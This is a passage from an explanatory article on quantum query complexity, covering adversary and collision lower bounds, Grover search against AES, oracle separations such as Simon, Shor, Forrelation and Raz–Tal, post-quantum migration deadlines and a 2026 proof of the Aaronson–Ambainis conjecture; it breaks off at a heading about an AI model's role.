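The same idea gives a general rule that requires only counting. One chooses some inputs with the answer "yes" and some with the answer "no", and links certain "yes" inputs to certain "no" inputs. Suppose each "yes" input has at least m links and each "no" input has at least m′. Suppose also that, for any given bit, at most l of the links from each "yes" input, and at most l′ of the links from each "no" input, lead to an input that differs in that bit. The number of queries needed is then at least proportional to √(mm′/(ll′)).

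One of Ambainis's new results concerned a two-move game in which the first player has √N moves, the second has √N replies to each, and the question is whether every move has a winning reply. The proof uses "yes" inputs in which each move has exactly one winning reply, and "no" inputs in which one move has none and the others have one each. It links two inputs if they differ in a single bit. A "yes" input has √N links, because any one of its √N winning replies can be removed. A "no" input also has √N links, because any of the √N replies to the move without a winning reply can be made a winning one. Each bit accounts for at most one of an input's links, so the lower bound is √N. The best earlier bound was the fourth root of N.

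Ambainis also proved a √N lower bound for inverting a permutation, which means finding the input that produces a given output when all outputs differ. Bennett and colleagues had proved a lower bound of only the cube root of N, and had written that they saw no evidence that this exponent was fundamental.

Peter Høyer, Troy Lee and Robert Špalek generalized the method in 2007 by giving the links weights that may be negative. The weights form a symmetric matrix Γ, with a zero wherever two inputs have the same answer. Let Γ_j be the same matrix with only the links between inputs that differ at bit j. The general adversary bound is the largest possible value of

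‖Γ‖ / max_j ‖Γ_j‖,

where ‖Γ‖ is the greatest factor by which Γ can stretch a vector. For OR, one can link the all-zero input to each of the N inputs with a single 1, using weight 1. Then ‖Γ‖ = √N and each ‖Γ_j‖ = 1, which again gives √N.

*Span programs and quantum query complexity* (Reichardt, 2009) proved that for yes-or-no functions this bound is within a logarithmic factor of the number of queries needed. *Reflections for quantum query algorithms* (Reichardt, 2010) removed that factor. Finding the best Γ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem paired here with a minimization problem that has the same optimal value. Reichardt turned every solution of the minimization problem into an algorithm that alternates a fixed reflection with one that queries the input, for a number of rounds proportional to the solution's value. Grover's algorithm also has this form, so every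 yes-or-no function has an algorithm with the same structure as Grover's that uses a number of queries within a constant factor of the minimum.

It also follows that when one function is applied to the outputs of another, the combined function's query count is the product of their query counts, up to a constant factor. The two-move game is an AND of √N ORs, each on √N bits. Each layer needs about N^(1/4) queries, so the game needs about √N queries.

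In practice the theorem is hard to use for designing algorithms. The matrix has a row for every input, so its size is exponential in N, and Reichardt notes that it is unclear how long the fixed reflection takes to carry out. The polynomial method is often easier to apply, though its bounds are not always tight. *A Direct Reduction from the Polynomial to the Adversary Method* (2023) shows how to convert any bound proved with polynomials into an adversary bound.

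### Collisions and the compressed oracle

Neither the hybrid argument nor Ambainis's original method gives a useful lower bound for the collision problem. In this problem, the box computes a function on n inputs, with the promise that either all its outputs are different or each output occurs exactly twice. Turning a function of one kind into one of the other requires changing at least half of its values. An algorithm can easily detect such a large change with a single query, so Ambainis's original method proves only that a constant number of queries is necessary.

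A classical algorithm can find a collision with about √n queries, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. In 1997 Gilles Brassard, Høyer and Alain Tapp gave a quantum algorithm that uses about n^(1/3) queries. It queries n^(1/3) inputs, stores their outputs, and then uses Grover's method to search for another input with one of the stored outputs. There are n^(1/3) such inputs among roughly n, so the search takes about √(n/n^(1/3)) = n^(1/3) queries.

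For several years nobody could rule out a quantum algorithm that solved the collision problem, telling a one-to-one function from a two-to-one function, in only a few queries. Aaronson used the polynomial method to prove a lower bound of n^(1/5) in 2002, and Yaoyun Shi soon raised it to n^(1/3), which matches the known algorithm. The result also gives a bound for element distinctness, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary list of n values contains a repeat. About √n random inputs of a two-to-one function probably include a collision, so a distinctness test that needed far fewer than n^(1/3) queries on those inputs would break the collision bound. Distinctness on n values must therefore take on the order of n^(2/3) queries or more, and Ambainis later found an algorithm that takes about that many.

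These bounds matter for hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint and are secure only if collisions are hard to find. For an ideal 256-bit hash, the cube root gives about 2^85 quantum queries, compared with 2^128 classical ones, but the algorithm also has to store about 2^85 values. Aaronson notes that Grover's method solves the collision problem with very little memory but takes √n queries, no fewer than the classical number. He still lists as an open problem whether an algorithm can use both few queries and little memory.

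Cryptographers also need to know how an attack performs on average against a random function. Classical proofs handle this by choosing each of the function's values only when the attacker asks for it and recording it in a list. This seems impossible with quantum queries, because one query can involve every input and keeping a record would disturb the attacker's state.

Mark Zhandry solved this problem in 2018 with the compressed oracle. Like Ambainis, he puts the box into a superposition, here one of all possible functions. He then describes each entry of the function's table in a different basis, in which an entry the attacker knows nothing about counts as blank. Each query changes at most one entry in each branch of the superposition, so after T queries every branch has at most T non-blank entries, and these serve as the list.

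Suppose the function has N possible outputs. The amplitude of lists that contain a particular output grows by at most about 1/√N per query, so the chance of finding that output within T queries is about T²/N, which matches the search bound. For collisions, the next query can match any of the i outputs already on the list, so the amplitude grows by about √(i/N). Adding this up over T queries gives T^(3/2)/√N, and squaring that gives a chance of about T³/N. The attacker therefore needs about N^(1/3) queries. Cryptographers have since used the technique to prove the security of the general construction behind ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant method for agreeing on secret keys that became a US standard in 2024.

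### How long a secret key has to be

A cipher such as AES, the most widely used, scrambles data with a secret key. An attacker who has a sample of text in both scrambled and unscrambled form can test any key, so finding the right one is a search. With 128-bit keys, N is 2^128 and Grover's method takes (π/4) × 2^64 steps, or about 1.4 × 10^19. Each step runs the whole cipher as an error-corrected quantum circuit, and the steps must run one after another. At a billion steps per second, far beyond any existing machine, the search would take about 460 years.

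Using S boxes side by side reduces the time only by a factor of √S. Zalka showed this by extending the hybrid argument. Each round of queries then has a total weight of S instead of 1, so the limit in step 4 becomes 4ST². Dividing the list among S separate computers does equally well.

| Quantum computers | Time at a billion steps per second each | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 years | 1.4 × 10^19 |
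| 10,000 | 4.6 years | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 months | 1.4 × 10^22 |

*Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications to parallel search* (2026) describes a parallel scheme that improves on an established one only in the lower-order terms.

Grover's algorithm takes about 2^64 steps to find a 128-bit key, and many machines cannot simply divide those steps among themselves, because they must run in sequence. People often overlook this when they say that the algorithm halves a key's effective length. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the AES standard, accounts for it in its criteria for quantum-resistant cryptography. NIST assumes that an attacker can run at most D gates one after another, and suggests values of D from 2^40 to 2^96. Its 2022 estimate for breaking a 128-bit AES key is 2^157/D gates in total. The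 total rises as D falls because halving the running time takes four times as many machines, which doubles the total work. Even with D = 2^64, the attack takes 2^93 gates.

NIST concludes that Grover's algorithm may give little or no advantage against AES, and that 128-bit keys should remain secure for decades. Its draft transition plan of November 2024 would, by 2035, end the use of the public-key codes that Shor's algorithm breaks, but it sets no end date for 128-bit AES. The US National Security Agency is more cautious and requires 256-bit keys in national security systems.

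### What query counts leave out

The design of AES is public, and no one has proved that an attacker has to treat it as a black box. Some simpler ciphers have a weakness that a quantum computer could exploit. The Even–Mansour cipher adds one key to the message, applies a public scrambling step and adds a second key. In 2012 Hidenori Kuwakado and Masakatu Morii observed that combining the cipher's output with the output of the public step gives a function whose period is the first key. Simon's algorithm finds this period in a number of queries proportional to the key length. The attack works only if the attacker can send superpositions to the device that holds the key, which ordinary devices don't allow.

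Classical algorithms that use a problem's structure can be faster than Grover's. For logical formulas in which each clause has three variables, Grover's method needs about 1.414^n steps to search all settings of n variables. A classical algorithm that Uwe Schöning published in 1999 needs about 1.334^n. For 100 variables, that is roughly 3 × 10^12 steps instead of 10^15. Quantum computers can speed up Schöning's algorithm to about 1.155^n steps, so they keep an advantage, but only by building on the better classical method.

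Query counts can also leave out what makes a problem hard. Beals and colleagues give the example of factoring a number whose digits are in the box. Quantum and classical computers both need about as many queries as there are digits, and the entire quantum advantage comes from the computation after the queries, which query complexity does not count.

Bennett and colleagues wrote that their theorem, which also yields an oracle relative to which NP lies outside BQP, does not rule out fast quantum algorithms for NP-complete problems. It rules out only those that test candidate solutions without using the structure of the problem. Proving that satisfiability has no fast algorithm of any kind would require also ruling out algorithms that use the formula itself, and that would prove that P differs from NP.

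## Oracle separations and what they are evidence of

An oracle separation concerns whole complexity classes, whereas a query lower bound concerns one problem about one black box. It is a proof that, for some oracle O, one kind of machine can efficiently solve a problem that another kind cannot, even though both can query O. BQP^O is the class of problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time with access to O. Each query counts as one step, as Watrous explains.

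### From a query bound to an oracle

*A Note on Oracle Separations for BQP* (Chen, 2016) describes diagonalization as the standard way to turn query bounds into oracle separations. The method starts with a yes-or-no problem about functions on n-bit strings that a quantum algorithm can solve in time polynomial in n, but for which every classical algorithm needs more queries than any polynomial in n.

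The oracle will hold one function for each n, and the task is to decide, given n, whether the function for that length is a "yes" case. We can put the infinitely many polynomial-time classical programs in a list. For the first program, we choose n so large that it does not have time to make enough queries. Some function then makes it err too often, and we put that function into the oracle at length n. We do the same for the second program, at a length so large that the first program had no time to query strings that long, so the new function cannot undo the first program's failure. Continuing down the list produces one oracle on which every classical program fails, while the quantum algorithm is right at every length.

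If the problem has a promise, whoever builds the oracle can make it satisfy that promise at every input length. Aaronson (2009) notes in *BQP and the Polynomial Hierarchy* that separating two classes on promise problems relative to an oracle is therefore equivalent to separating them on ordinary yes-or-no problems relative to an oracle.

### Simon's problem

In Simon's problem, the box computes a function f from n bits to n bits, and the task is to find a secret n-bit string s that is not all zeros. The promise is that two different inputs have the same output if and only if they differ in exactly the positions where s has a 1.

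Suppose n = 3 and s = 110. The inputs then form four pairs with equal outputs: 000 and 110, 001 and 111, 010 and 100, 011 and 101. One run of the quantum algorithm has four steps:

1. Hadamard gates on three qubits at 0 give all eight inputs the amplitude 1/√8.
2. A single query writes f(x) next to each input x.
3. Measuring the output gives one of the four possible values at random. Suppose it is the value that 010 and 100 share. Only these two inputs remain, each with amplitude 1/√2.
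4. A second round of Hadamard gates sends each remaining input x to every string y. The sign is negative if x and y both have a 1 in an odd number of positions.

Measuring the input right after step 3 would be useless, because it would give one member of a random pair and destroy the other. Step 4 makes the two members interfere:

| y | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
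| From 010 | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| From 100 | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ | −¼ |
| Total | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ | −½ |

The four remaining strings are those that share an even number of 1s with s. Any other pair in step 3 would have left the same four, with different signs. Each run therefore gives a random equation about s. The result 001 means that the third bit of s is 0, and 110 means that the first two bits are equal. Since s is not 000, these two results together show that s is 110. In general, n − 1 independent equations determine s, and collecting them takes fewer than n + 1 runs on average.

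A classical algorithm learns about s only by comparing outputs. With k queries it can compare k(k − 1)/2 pairs of inputs, and each pair that doesn't match rules out one candidate for s. For n = 3, four well-chosen queries are always enough, so the quantum method has no advantage. For n = 100, a million queries rule out at most 5 × 10^11 of about 10^30 candidates. A classical algorithm needs around 10^15 queries for a reasonable chance of success, compared with about 100 on a quantum computer. Unlike the gap in Deutsch and Jozsa's problem, this gap remains even if the classical algorithm may err. A diagonalization argument then gives an oracle relative to which BQP is larger than BPP.

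### From Simon's algorithm to Shor's

Shor replaced Simon's bit-flipping pattern with a pattern that repeats under ordinary addition. To factor N, he used the function f(x) that gives the remainder when a^x is divided by N. Its period is the order r needed for factoring. For N = 15 and a = 2, the values are 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The algorithm puts Q inputs into superposition, where Q is a power of 2 that is at least N², here 256. After computing f, it measures the output. If the result is 4, the remaining inputs are 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 254. The algorithm then applies the quantum Fourier transform in place of Simon's Hadamard gates. A Hadamard gate can only keep or reverse the sign of a route, while the Fourier transform rotates the amplitude of the route from x to y by a fraction xy/Q of a full circle. Routes from inputs that are 4 apart reinforce one another only if 4y/256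 is a whole number, so the measured y is 0, 64, 128 or 192. Dividing by 256 gives 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. The denominators of ¼ and ¾ give r = 4, and after either of the other two results the algorithm must be run again.

When r doesn't divide Q, the measured value is usually only close to a multiple of Q/r. The choice of Q ensures that only one fraction with a denominator below N is close enough to fit.

An ordinary circuit computes f in polynomial time, so the finished algorithm needs no oracle. The classical lower bound does not apply to factoring, because the best classical methods use number theory instead of treating f as a black box. These methods are far faster than a black-box search for the period but still take more than polynomial time. Nobody has proved that a polynomial-time classical method is impossible.

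### What Shor's algorithm did to public-key standards

Most public-key cryptography used since the 1970s relies on the difficulty of either factoring or computing discrete logarithms (finding the exponent x from a and a^x). Shor's algorithm solves both problems. In 2024, thirty years after Shor found it, NIST adopted its first three replacement standards, FIPS 203, 204 and 205. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* describes them as the basis for the US migration. FIPS 203 covers agreement on secret keys, and the other two cover digital signatures.

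FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* notes that no one is known to have a quantum computer that can break the old codes. The deadlines for replacing them have still moved closer. A US memorandum of 2022 aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035. An executive order of 22 June 2026 requires federal agencies to change key agreement on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and digital signatures by the end of 2031. According to *The Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation*, the order's definition of high-value assets excludes national security systems. A budget office memorandum two days after the order kept 2035 for full migration. *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that NIST published a roadmap in October 2026 to help organizations plan the change.

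The main reason to act early is that an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a quantum computer can break the encryption. Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, told FedScoop that for this reason even 2031 is far too late.

Shor's algorithm is a reason to abandon the old codes, but it doesn't show that the new ones are safe, because their security rests on unproved conjectures. According to Techzine, two researchers at KU Leuven broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's selection process, in 62 minutes without a quantum computer.

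### Recursive Fourier sampling

Bernstein and Vazirani's 1993 oracle problem, recursive Fourier sampling, starts from a simpler task. A box hides an n-bit string s and, given x, returns 1 if x and s both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. A classical algorithm needs n queries to learn s because each answer is one bit, but a quantum algorithm needs only one query. It uses the sign trick from Deutsch's problem to give each x a sign that depends on the box's answer. Hadamard gates applied to s would produce the same pattern of signs, so applying them to this pattern gives s.

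Bernstein and Vazirani widened the gap by nesting the task. The algorithm must compute a given one-bit function of s, and each answer from the box is now the solution to a smaller problem of the same kind. Each extra level multiplies the number of classical queries by about n but the number of quantum queries by only 2, because the quantum algorithm must run each subroutine forwards and then backwards to erase its scratch work. With log₂ n levels, the quantum algorithm needs about n queries and a classical one about n^(log n). For n = 1,000, the quantum algorithm needs roughly a thousand queries and the classical one roughly 10^30.

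The same problem gives an oracle relative to which BQP is not contained in NP. But until 2018, theorists had no oracle relative to which BQP was not contained in AM, a class like NP except that the checker first sends the prover a random challenge.

Other oracles favour classical classes. Diagonalizing with the search lower bound gives an oracle relative to which NP is not contained in BQP. Aaronson (2004), in *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, strengthened this result by giving the quantum computer "advice", a quantum state that may be arbitrarily hard to prepare but depends only on the length of the input. Relative to a suitable oracle, even a quantum computer with such advice cannot solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

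### Forrelation and the polynomial hierarchy

Nearly all problems with known fast quantum algorithms, including factoring, are in NP, since one can check a proposed answer quickly. To find evidence that quantum computers can go beyond the whole polynomial hierarchy, Aaronson devised a problem now called Forrelation. Two boxes compute functions f and g from n bits to +1 or −1. Their forrelation is

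Φ = 2^(−3n/2) × the sum over all x and y of f(x) (−1)^(x·y) g(y),

where x·y is the number of positions in which both strings have a 1. The sum measures how well g matches the Fourier transform of f, and Φ always lies between −1 and 1. For n = 2, if f and g both take the values 1, 1, 1, −1, then Φ = 1. For two random functions on many bits, it is almost always close to 0. The problem is to tell a pair with noticeably large Φ from a random pair.

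The quantum algorithm applies Hadamard gates, queries f, applies Hadamard gates again, queries g, and applies Hadamard gates a third time. The amplitude of the all-zero string is then Φ. A classical algorithm needs about 2^(n/2)/n queries, because any small set of values looks random.

Besides sampling values, the hierarchy can estimate how many terms in a huge sum are positive, to within a small percentage. But Φ is the small difference left when the positive and negative terms almost cancel, and a small percentage error in either count is larger than that difference. In *The relativized BQP vs. PH problem (1993-2018)*, Aaronson attributes the hierarchy's seeming inability to help to these cancellations.

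A proof has to rule out every possible method, so theorists convert machines in the hierarchy into circuits. Such a machine evaluates a fixed number of alternating "there exists" and "for every" conditions on the oracle. Replacing each "there exists" with an OR gate and each "for every" with an AND gate gives a circuit with a constant number of layers. The circuit takes the oracle's entire table of N = 2^n values as input and may have up to 2^(poly(n)) gates. The proof then only has to show that no such circuit solves Forrelation.

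Aaronson showed in 2009 that the existence of an oracle putting BQP outside the polynomial hierarchy would follow from a conjecture about distributions that look random on every small set of bits. He later found a counterexample to the conjecture. The 2009 paper also claimed oracles that put BQP outside two smaller classes, but Chen found errors in both proofs. One class consists of what classical computers can do with postselection, where the probability of acceptance is a ratio. The proof for that class used the ratio of two averages where it needed the average of the ratios. Chen gave new proofs of both separations.

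Raz and Tal (2018), in *Oracle Separation of BQP and PH*, finally proved the separation for a variant of Forrelation. They compared an algorithm's probability of accepting an input from a specially constructed distribution with its probability of accepting a uniformly random input. The difference is called the algorithm's advantage.

| Method | Advantage | In terms of n |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum algorithm with one query | at least a constant times 1/log N | at least a constant times 1/n |
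| Constant-depth circuit of allowed size | at most polylog(N)/√N | at most poly(n)/2^(n/2) |

The quantum advantage is small, but polynomially many repetitions make the answer almost certainly correct. The classical advantage is exponentially small, so the classical answer is still close to a guess after that many repetitions. For n = 100, the quantum advantage is roughly 1 in 100 and the classical advantage is roughly 1 in 10^15, ignoring logarithmic factors, which may be large.

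### How the Raz–Tal proof works

Aaronson's construction draws N random numbers from a bell curve, computes their Hadamard transform, and uses the signs of both lists as f and g. Raz and Tal shrink the numbers until almost all lie between −1 and 1, then turn each number z into +1 with probability (1 + z)/2 and into −1 otherwise.

This makes the circuit easier to analyse. Its output equals a polynomial in which no input bit is squared, so the polynomial's average over the coin tosses is its value at the original numbers. Its average over uniformly random bits is its value when every number is 0. Raz and Tal therefore had to show that replacing the zeros with the correlated numbers hardly changes the polynomial's average.

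Terms with two variables contribute little because the correlation between any two of the numbers is at most about 1/√N, and Tal had already proved that the absolute values of these terms' coefficients add up to only polylog(N). For terms with very many variables, the same estimate is far too large. Raz and Tal therefore split the move into N independent steps, each 1/√N times the size, whose total has exactly the same distribution. In a single step, a product of k variables shrinks by a factor of N^(k/2). After N steps, the bound on two-variable terms is unchanged, but four-variable terms have an extra factor of 1/N, and longer terms are smaller still. The bounds for the first step must also hold for every later step, which follows from a method that other researchers had developed for generating pseudorandom bits.

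### Oracles with almost any combination of classes

If P equals NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy equals P. The Raz–Tal oracle suggests that quantum computers might keep an advantage even then. Aaronson, Ingram and Kretschmer (2021), in *The Acrobatics of BQP*, built oracles that realize this possibility and several others.

| What holds relative to some oracle | Proved by |
|---|---|
| P = BQP, yet the polynomial hierarchy has infinitely many levels | Fortnow and Rogers |
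| P = NP, yet BQP contains every problem solvable in polynomial time with a #P oracle | Aaronson and colleagues |
| P ≠ NP, yet quantum computers can solve every problem whose quantum proofs they can check | Aaronson and colleagues |
| NP^BQP is not contained in BQP^PH | Aaronson and colleagues |

The last row answers a question Fortnow asked in 2005. Suppose an algorithm receives a long list of Forrelation instances and must decide whether at least one has a large Φ. A machine of type NP^BQP guesses which one and checks it with a quantum computer. In BQP^PH, the quantum computer cannot search the list fast enough, and the hierarchy it can call on for searching cannot recognize a forrelated pair. The hard part of the proof was showing that combining them does not help. It had to rule out, for example, that the hierarchy could merge the whole list into one new Forrelation instance without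 being able to solve any of the originals.

The order would not matter in this way for algorithms that used coin tosses instead of quantum mechanics, because one can toss all the coins in advance and treat the results as part of the input to an ordinary program. Aaronson and colleagues trace most of their separations to the fact that quantum algorithms have no equivalent step.

### The dispute over relativized evidence

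In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle relative to which P equals NP and another relative to which they differ, so an argument that works for every oracle cannot settle whether P equals NP. The same limit applies to P and BQP, which are equal relative to an oracle for a PSPACE-complete problem and different relative to an oracle based on Simon's problem. Few people dispute this use of oracles to test proof methods, but there is disagreement about whether a separation is also evidence about computers without an oracle.

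The best-known counterexample involves interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited time questions a powerful prover that may lie. In 1988 Fortnow and Michael Sipser found an oracle relative to which such proofs cannot always show that a formula has no solution. By 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Fortnow and others, had proved that without an oracle, interactive proofs work for every problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. The checker converts the formula into a polynomial and asks about its values at numbers other than 0 and 1, where a lie is easy to catch. This requires access to the formula itself, because an oracle that only answers questions about bits does not provide those values.

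Oracle results can mislead even when the oracles are random rather than specially constructed. In 1981 Charles Bennett and John Gill hypothesized that whatever holds for almost every random oracle also holds without one. Richard Chang and six colleagues refuted this in 1994 by showing that IP and PSPACE, which are equal without an oracle, differ relative to almost every random oracle.

Aaronson defends oracle separations as lower bounds in a concrete model that counts queries. On this view, a class that does better in that model has "cleared the first possible obstacle" to being more powerful. He also shows how to remove the oracle by treating the N values in its table as an ordinary input. In these terms, the Raz–Tal theorem shows that a quantum computer with random access to its input can solve, in time proportional to log N, a promise problem that constant-depth circuits of polynomial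 size cannot solve. This result is unconditional, but it concerns much weaker classes than BQP and PH.

The record of earlier results is mixed:

| Result with a black box | Situation without one |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers find hidden periods quickly | Shor's algorithm factors in polynomial time |
| Quantum computers cannot search quickly enough to solve NP-complete problems | No one has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm or ruled one out |
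| Interactive proofs cannot always show that a formula has no solution | They can |
| Quantum computers cannot test quickly whether two graphs are the same apart from their labels | László Babai found a nearly polynomial classical algorithm in 2015 |

The last row follows from the collision bound. If neither graph has symmetries, a list of every relabelling of both graphs contains each entry once when the graphs differ and twice when they match. For graphs with 50 vertices, an algorithm that only compares entries needs on the order of 10^21 quantum queries. Babai's algorithm avoids the list by using group theory.

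Both misleading black-box results were lower bounds, and in each case the better method used information that the box hides. Fast black-box algorithms, such as period finding, are a more reliable guide. Aaronson and colleagues argue that failures like IP = PSPACE are rare, and that almost all come from algebraic methods in interactive proofs. This is some reassurance about BQP, but the track record is short because theorists have settled very few major questions about these classes by any method.

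### A separation from September 2026

Theorists still use oracles when they have no other formal evidence. In *The Commuting Local Hamiltonian Problem*, Shalit and Zhandry (2026) study a special case of the problem of deciding whether the lowest energy of a physical system lies below one value or above another. The energy is a sum of terms that each involve only a few particles. The general problem is complete for QMA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a quantum state as proof. In the special case, the terms commute, meaning that one can measure them all together without any measurement disturbing another. Researchers have shown that several families of such systems are in NP, but nobody had formal evidence that the commuting problem as a whole is easier than QMA.

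The commuting problem is complete for the class QIMA, in which the checker tests a quantum proof with commuting operations. Shalit and Zhandry construct an oracle relative to which BQP is not contained in QIMA. They again use Forrelation as the hard problem, which a quantum computer solves with a constant number of queries. A QIMA checker needs at least about β2^n queries, where β is the largest forrelation allowed in a "no" case. If β = 0.01 and n = 100, that is more than 10^28 queries. This is evidence that the commuting problem cannot express every quantum computation and is therefore not QMA-complete.

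The evidence depends on how one gives QIMA access to an oracle. Shalit and Zhandry require every test that makes a quantum query to be a reflection, an operation that cancels itself when applied twice. This requirement does not change the class when there is no oracle, but the oracle separation depends on it. They prove that if the tests may deviate from reflections by even 1 divided by a polynomial in n, QIMA becomes as powerful as QMA.

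## Whether large quantum speedups need structured problems

Simon's and Shor's algorithms need a function with a hidden repeating pattern, and hardly any functions have one. Among functions from 3 bits to 3 bits, about 1 in 1,400 satisfies Simon's promise. For functions from 4 bits to 4 bits, the fraction is about 1 in 2.4 billion. Theorists long suspected that yes-or-no problems allow an exponential reduction in queries only on such rare inputs. They proved a first version of this in 1998 and a much stronger one in November 2026.

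### Functions without a promise

In the 1998 paper that introduced the polynomial method, Beals and colleagues also proved a limit on quantum speedups for yes-or-no functions that have an answer for every input. If a quantum algorithm computes such a function with T queries, a classical algorithm that never errs can compute it with at most a constant times T^6 queries.

The proof uses an input with many separate groups of bits, where flipping any one group changes the answer. Let b be the largest number of such groups in any input. Detecting whether one of these b groups has been flipped is as hard as searching a list of b items, so T is at least proportional to √b.

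The classical algorithm relies on certificates, sets of bits whose values settle the answer. Every input has a certificate of at most b² bits. A "yes" certificate and a "no" certificate must disagree on some bit, because otherwise one input could contain both. So each time the algorithm reads the bits of a possible "yes" certificate, it also makes progress against every "no" certificate, and b rounds are enough. The total is b³ queries, or about T^6. The argument fails with a promise, because the promise may exclude the input that contains both certificates.

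In 2020 Aaronson and four colleagues lowered the sixth power to the fourth. A function that other researchers constructed in 2015 shows that the fourth power is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

### Two forms of the conjecture

This left open what happens when a promise excludes some inputs but not nearly all of them. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson recalls working on the question around 1999, after Fortnow and Rogers had raised a version of it. He and Ambainis later published it as a conjecture, which they described as folklore. Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries to a string of bits. The conjecture is that, for any small ε and δ, some classical algorithm estimates the quantum algorithm's probability of answering "yes" to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs, using a number of queries polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

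Around 2008 Aaronson noticed that this would follow from a statement about polynomials, now known as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n variables whose value lies between 0 and 1 whenever every variable is 0 or 1. Its variance, Var(p), measures how much it varies over random inputs. The influence of variable i is the average of

(p(x) − p(x with bit i flipped))²

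over all inputs x. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that some variable always has influence at least (Var(p)/d)^C, where C is the same constant for all polynomials. The number of variables does not appear in the bound.

Two examples show why the bound has to include both the variance and the degree. In the average of 100 bits, each bit has an influence of only 1/10,000, but the variance is also small, at 1/400. In a majority vote among 101 bits, the variance is 1/4, and flipping one bit changes the result about 8% of the time. As the number of bits grows, this percentage shrinks towards zero while the variance stays at 1/4. This is consistent with the bound because the degree of majority grows with the number of bits.

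### From an influential variable to a simulation

By the polynomial method, the probability that a T-query quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits. A classical algorithm can therefore proceed as follows:

1. Work out the polynomial from the description of the quantum algorithm, which takes no queries.
2. Query the variable with the largest influence and substitute its value, which leaves a polynomial in the remaining variables.
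3. Repeat step 2 until the variance is below ε²δ/2, then output the polynomial's average value.

The low variance in step 3 ensures that the output is off by more than ε on at most a fraction δ/2 of the inputs. The procedure is also unlikely to need too many queries. The influences of all the variables initially add up to at most 2T, and each query lowers the expected sum by the influence of the variable queried. If that influence is always at least τ, the average number of queries is at most 2T/τ. The chance of needing more than 4T/(δτ) queries is then at most δ/2.

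### The proof that failed

Theorists already knew that the conjecture holds for polynomials that take only the values 0 and 1. For general polynomials, the best known bounds shrank exponentially with the degree, so a simulation based on them could need exponentially many queries.

In November 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a 19-page proof, which would have given a simulation with about T^18 queries. Aaronson worked through the whole proof, accepting some standard facts without checking them, and was enthusiastic. Then Paata Ivanisvili found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma, and Keller and Klein withdrew the paper. The problem was still open in September 2026, when *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) described it as central.

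### Turturean's proof

On 6 November 2026 Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a physics research startup, announced a new proof. Turturean (2026), in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*, shows that some variable has influence at least about

0.0025 × Var(p)^(5/2)/d^6,

which is never less than (Var(p)/d)^7. Four days later a group from Stanford and MIT published a simplified account, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, with weaker exponents.

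The argument extends certificates to functions whose values are not just 0 and 1. A fractional certificate at an input x gives every bit a weight, chosen so that flipping any set of bits changes the function by at most their total weight. Its size is the sum of all the weights. For the average of n bits, each bit gets weight 1/n and the size is 1. Agarwal and Ben-David had already proved that a polynomial of degree d has a fractional certificate of size at most a constant times d² at every input. Their proof uses the same kind of limit on a polynomial's slope as the proof of the lower bound for quantum search. The rest of the argument does not use the degree.

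The next step turns p into a yes-or-no function by choosing a threshold t and answering "yes" when p(x) > t. Dividing the old weights by |p(x) − t| gives certificates for the new function. Turturean proved that for any yes-or-no function that is not constant,

largest influence ≥ 4 × A₁ × A₀.

Here A₁ is the average of 1/cost over all inputs, counting "no" inputs as zero, and A₀ is the same with "yes" and "no" exchanged. If the answer is the first bit of the input, every certificate has cost 1, both averages are ½, and the two sides are equal. Inputs with p(x) close to t have certificates with very high cost, but they add only small terms to the averages. A bound based on the highest certificate cost would be useless here.

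Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang had proposed a similar plan in 2023, based on a conjecture that used certificates for only one of the two answers. Turturean found a counterexample, a function that divides its input bits into 1,024 groups of ten and answers "yes" if some group is all 1s. Ten bits are enough to certify a "yes", yet flipping any single bit changes the answer at most 0.2% of the time. The new inequality still holds for this function because certifying a "no" takes at least 1,024 bits.

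Turturean proves the inequality by rearranging the "yes" inputs, sending each input x to another "yes" input that is as close as possible to the opposite of x. For each bit i, the number of inputs where bit i stays unflipped must be at most the number of "yes" inputs where flipping bit i gives a "no". Going through the bits in order and flipping each one unless that would give a "no" meets this requirement.

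Now suppose that the opposite of x is a "no" input y. Moving from y to any "yes" input means changing bits with a total weight of at least 1 in y's certificate. These are the bits that the rearrangement did not flip. If they all have small weights, there must be many of them, and leaving many bits unflipped requires large influences. To ensure that the weights are small, the rearrangement must flip every heavy bit, which the easy method cannot guarantee. Turturean instead uses a determinant, which adds up all possible rearrangements with plus and minus signs. Many cancel, and he shows that at least one of the rest flips every heavy bit and still respects the limits.

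Any "yes" input and any "no" input are opposite corners of the smaller cube in which only the bits where they differ can vary. Summing the result over all these cubes gives the inequality, and averaging over thresholds then gives the corresponding inequality for p.

### The part played by an AI model

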